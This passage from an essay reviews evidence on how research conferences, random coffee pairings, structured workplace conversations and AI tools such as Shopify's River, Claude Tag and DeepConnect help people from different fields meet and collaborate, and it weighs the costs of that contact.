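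People who team up might do so because they suit each other, so Zajdela and colleagues compared one conference's schedule with 2,500 others that the organisers could equally well have chosen. If the schedule made no difference, the eventual partners should have spent about as much time together under the alternatives as under the real one. The real schedule gave them more time together than over 99 percent of the alternatives, and the only exceptions had exactly the same small groups as the real one. This is strong evidence that the groups affected who teamed up, at least at that conference.

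The groups may not have increased teamwork overall. RCSA (2025) reports that 88 percent of participants at in-person Scialogs submit a proposal, so nearly everybody ends up in a team. If a chemist is going to apply with somebody by the third day anyway, the groups mainly influence whether that person is another chemist or a physicist. That is still useful for anyone who wants more contact between fields, but organizers of a conference without grants shouldn't expect anything close to a ninefold increase.

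Zajdela and colleagues found no significant link between the time people spent together and whether their proposal won funding. Only 25 of the 109 proposals were funded, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. RCSA keeps records of the papers that participants later publish, which would allow a better test.

Getting three people to team up is harder. Zajdela and Landry (2026), in *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, found only 52 teams of three among about 114,000 possible trios. In their model, half an hour together in a group of three multiplied a trio's odds of applying together by 22. But the odds for three people who had shared no sessions were about 1 in 20,000, so half an hour raised them only to about 1 in 900. Zajdela and Landry say these results alone don't establish cause and effect.

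During the pandemic, Scialog moved online. According to RCSA, time in assigned groups had a similar effect on who teamed up as it had in person, but the online conferences were only about half as good at building a wider community. The organisers tried a virtual happy hour, but many people skipped it because they were tired after a day of video calls. Scheduled discussions seem fairly easy to move online, but the conversations people have over dinner seem much harder to replace.

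Scialog participants now learn in advance who will be in their small groups, and they look each other up. An AI assistant could help a lot by explaining a stranger's papers to someone from another field before they meet.

### Random coffees and scheduled calls

A cheaper idea is to pair people at random for coffee. Nesta, a British innovation charity, calls its version "Randomised Coffee Trials", in which staff meet a random colleague for 20 to 30 minutes a week. Despite the name, the scheme isn't an experiment. No published trial seems to have tested random coffees or lunches among researchers, so the evidence comes from other kinds of research.

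In summer 2020, a large global firm held its internship online for 1,370 interns. *Virtual water coolers* (Choudhury, Lane and Bojinov, 2023) reports an experiment that randomly assigned them to five groups. The first had a weekly half-hour video chat with three or four other interns, and the second had the same kind of chat with a senior manager present. The third could send managers written questions, the fourth worked on a group project, and the fifth had only the usual networking events.

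Interns who chatted with a manager were 7.3 percentage points more likely to receive a job offer than those who did the group project, according to the World Bank's *Onboarding summer interns in a virtual work environment*, a review of an early version of the study. But they were only about 2 points ahead of the interns who got nothing extra, a difference that could be chance. Subtracting the published differences from each other gives a rough estimate for the other activities.

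| Weekly activity | Interns | Job offers compared with no extra activity |
|---|---|---|
| Video chat with a senior manager | 219 | +2 points |
| Video chat among interns | 218 | −0.4 points |
| Written questions to managers | 223 | about −2.6 points |
| Group project | 192 | about −5 points |

The chats with managers look good partly because they are compared with the project, which did so badly. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that these activities helped interns get to know people but also took up their time. In the 2023 version, the chats may have helped when they were regular, or when the manager and the interns were demographically similar. The World Bank's reviewer, David McKenzie, points out that the early version made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Nobody recorded what people said in the chats, so the managers might just have recommended interns they liked.

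Conversations with a clear purpose were more effective in a sales call centre. In *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020) gave 653 sales agents random partners for four weeks. Some pairs received worksheets that told them to discuss their problems and write down each other's advice, and then had a free lunch together. Their revenue per call rose by 24 percent relative to agents who had partners but no instructions to meet. Twenty weeks later, agents who had held these meetings were still selling 18 to 21 percent more. (The paper's published abstract gives a more cautious figure for the gain, over 15 percent.) Paying pairs for joint improvement also raised sales, but only while the payments lasted.

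Before the meetings, the agents already knew who the best sellers were and believed that their help would be worth money, but they hadn't asked for it. One blamed an "intimidation factor" and said the meetings gave her an excuse to talk to a top seller. Researchers who take their questions to an AI assistant for fear of looking foolish might benefit from a similar excuse. But the sales agents all did the same job and could use a good tip on the next call. A biologist and a statistician would need far longer to find out how they could help each other.

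Only one of these experiments measured ideas. In *Conversations and idea generation*, Hasan and Koning (2019) randomly assigned conversation partners at a start-up boot camp. The camp was held in New Delhi in 2014 and had more than 100 entrepreneurs (Stanford GSB, 2016). People who were open to new experiences came up with better product ideas when their partners were extroverts, perhaps because extroverts share more of what they know. This is the closest thing to proof that random conversations can produce ideas. It also suggests that a coffee scheme would help some pairs much more than others.

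### Using AI where colleagues can see it

Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code, said the team's work had begun to feel lonely because everyone spent so much time with their AI agents. In Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees' work a 'lonely experience'*, Fung says the team responded with hackathons, which are short events where people build things together, and with lunches where colleagues program in pairs and show each other how they use Claude Code. She considers both a success and says she learns something every time she watches somebody work, but she gives no measurements. The lunches are for people who already work together, so they probably reduce loneliness more than they bring in ideas from other fields.

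The e-commerce company Shopify has an AI agent, River, that works in the company's chat system and refuses private messages, so employees have to ask it questions in a public channel. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, reports in *Learning on the Shop floor* (2026) that 5,938 employees used River in 30 days. He describes a support engineer who watched an engineer in another channel get River to find the right log query, and did the same the next day. So people can learn something useful from a department they have never contacted. Willison compares this to the image generator Midjourney, whose early users had to work in public channels and learned from each other's prompts.

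Shopify's engineers say that when a conversation with River goes well, a second person joins in and adds something. They don't say how often this happens, which would be the most useful number. Lütke likes that the next person with the same question "does not have to ask it", but asking is one way colleagues get to know each other. However, participants in the help-seeking experiment were more willing to involve colleagues who could see their conversation with the AI.

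Anthropic released a similar product, Claude Tag, in June 2026. Cat Wu, a head of product there, told Fortune (2026) that the company's earlier tools were "very single-player". In Claude Tag, everybody in a channel shares one Claude and can see what it is doing. Claude can also point out relevant information from other channels, which the two groups of ten in the earlier example needed after losing their bridge.

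But administrators decide which channels share a memory. For example, a Claude set up for sales won't pass its memories to one set up for engineering (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Tag*, 2026). Companies have good reasons for such barriers, but the barriers block information exactly where a bridging tie would carry it. People can also still message Claude privately, and two of the three employees in Todorova (2026), *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag*, keep private channels with it.

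Todorova's examples show that the same tool can start a conversation or end one. One employee had Claude search months of messages for everyone who had requested a certain feature, and within 26 minutes had a list of people to contact. Another was in a slightly tense discussion about what a document should cover. Instead of trying to settle it, she asked Claude to read the messages and write the document.

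### Assistants that make introductions

AI can also suggest whom to meet. *DeepConnect* (Feng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks a project into tasks and finds researchers whose papers suggest they could help. It shows where their field and the user's use different terms, then lets the user rehearse a conversation with a simulated version of each researcher. Twelve researchers tried the system and, on average, rated their wish to use it again 4.83 out of 5. Feng and colleagues didn't track whether any of them contacted anyone, and say future work should.

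The rehearsals might even make contact less likely. An engineer building a robotic glove discussed it with a simulated computer scientist. She noticed the term "pose estimation" among the other field's vocabulary and realised a small camera could help the glove detect what its wearer wanted to grasp. She got a good idea from another field, but the real computer scientist never heard about the glove. Another participant found the simulated chats much more efficient than reading a researcher's papers, and some users may well decide they don't need the real person.

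Other systems try to improve the match. *Interactive Graph Visualization and Teaming Recommendation* (2025) describes one that shows which co-authors connect the user to a suggested partner, so the user could ask one of them for an introduction. In *CoWeaver*, Gu, Chu and colleagues (2026) also consider what the other person would gain from working together, which seems sensible, since busy experts have little reason to answer a stranger. But they tested their system on 400 computer-generated pairs, and the "collaborator" it recommends can be an AI agent.

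*MirrorMind* (2025) tests whether a system can pick a paper's real co-author from a list of candidates. This rewards a system for predicting partnerships that people formed without it. The Harvard experiment is a better model. Developers could give introductions to a random half of the researchers who want them, then count the meetings and joint papers in both halves.

Once people from different fields are in the same room, an assistant could help them understand each other. *Aïra* (Mirji, Degbotse and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that works from a recording or transcript of a meeting, though people from several fields still have to attend that meeting. The assistant sets out how each discipline sees the problem, explains confusing terms and lists disagreements. It also suggests which other fields the group should hear from, which could lead to new contacts. A trial with 17 people, in a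 summer programme for philosophers and neuroscientists, tested whether the system was workable but not whether it improved their research.

### What contact costs

Scialog's four conferences took about 760 person-days, not counting travel, or 7 for each proposal and 30 for each one that won funding. A random coffee takes only half an hour, but one a week adds up to 23 hours over a working year of 46 weeks. If one chat in ten led to a useful outside idea, as in the earlier invented example, each idea would take five hours of chats. If only one in a hundred did, each would take fifty hours. Better matching could therefore help more than extra coffees.

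Meetings also break up the quiet time in which people develop ideas. One solution is to concentrate contact into short periods, as Scialog does. Occasional contact worked best in the experiment on groups solving problems.

Some people find this contact unpleasant. Lütke admits that asking for help feels different when the whole company can see the question, and a nervous newcomer might stop asking. Mathematicians who worry about rumours would have even more reason to avoid a searchable public channel. Smaller channels would help with both problems, though fewer outsiders would see the questions. Written questions and polls may also help. *Integration of virtual platforms for enhanced conference experience* cites reports that such features encouraged people at online conferences to speak up in networking sessions when they normally wouldn't.

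McKenzie warns that if newcomers benefit most from meeting senior people who resemble them, the few senior women and members of minorities will have to attend more of these meetings than everyone else.

People who work better alone can still add variety to a group. A research leader could give each member a different starting point, as Anthropic's researchers did with their AI agents, and bring everyone together only when they have something to compare.
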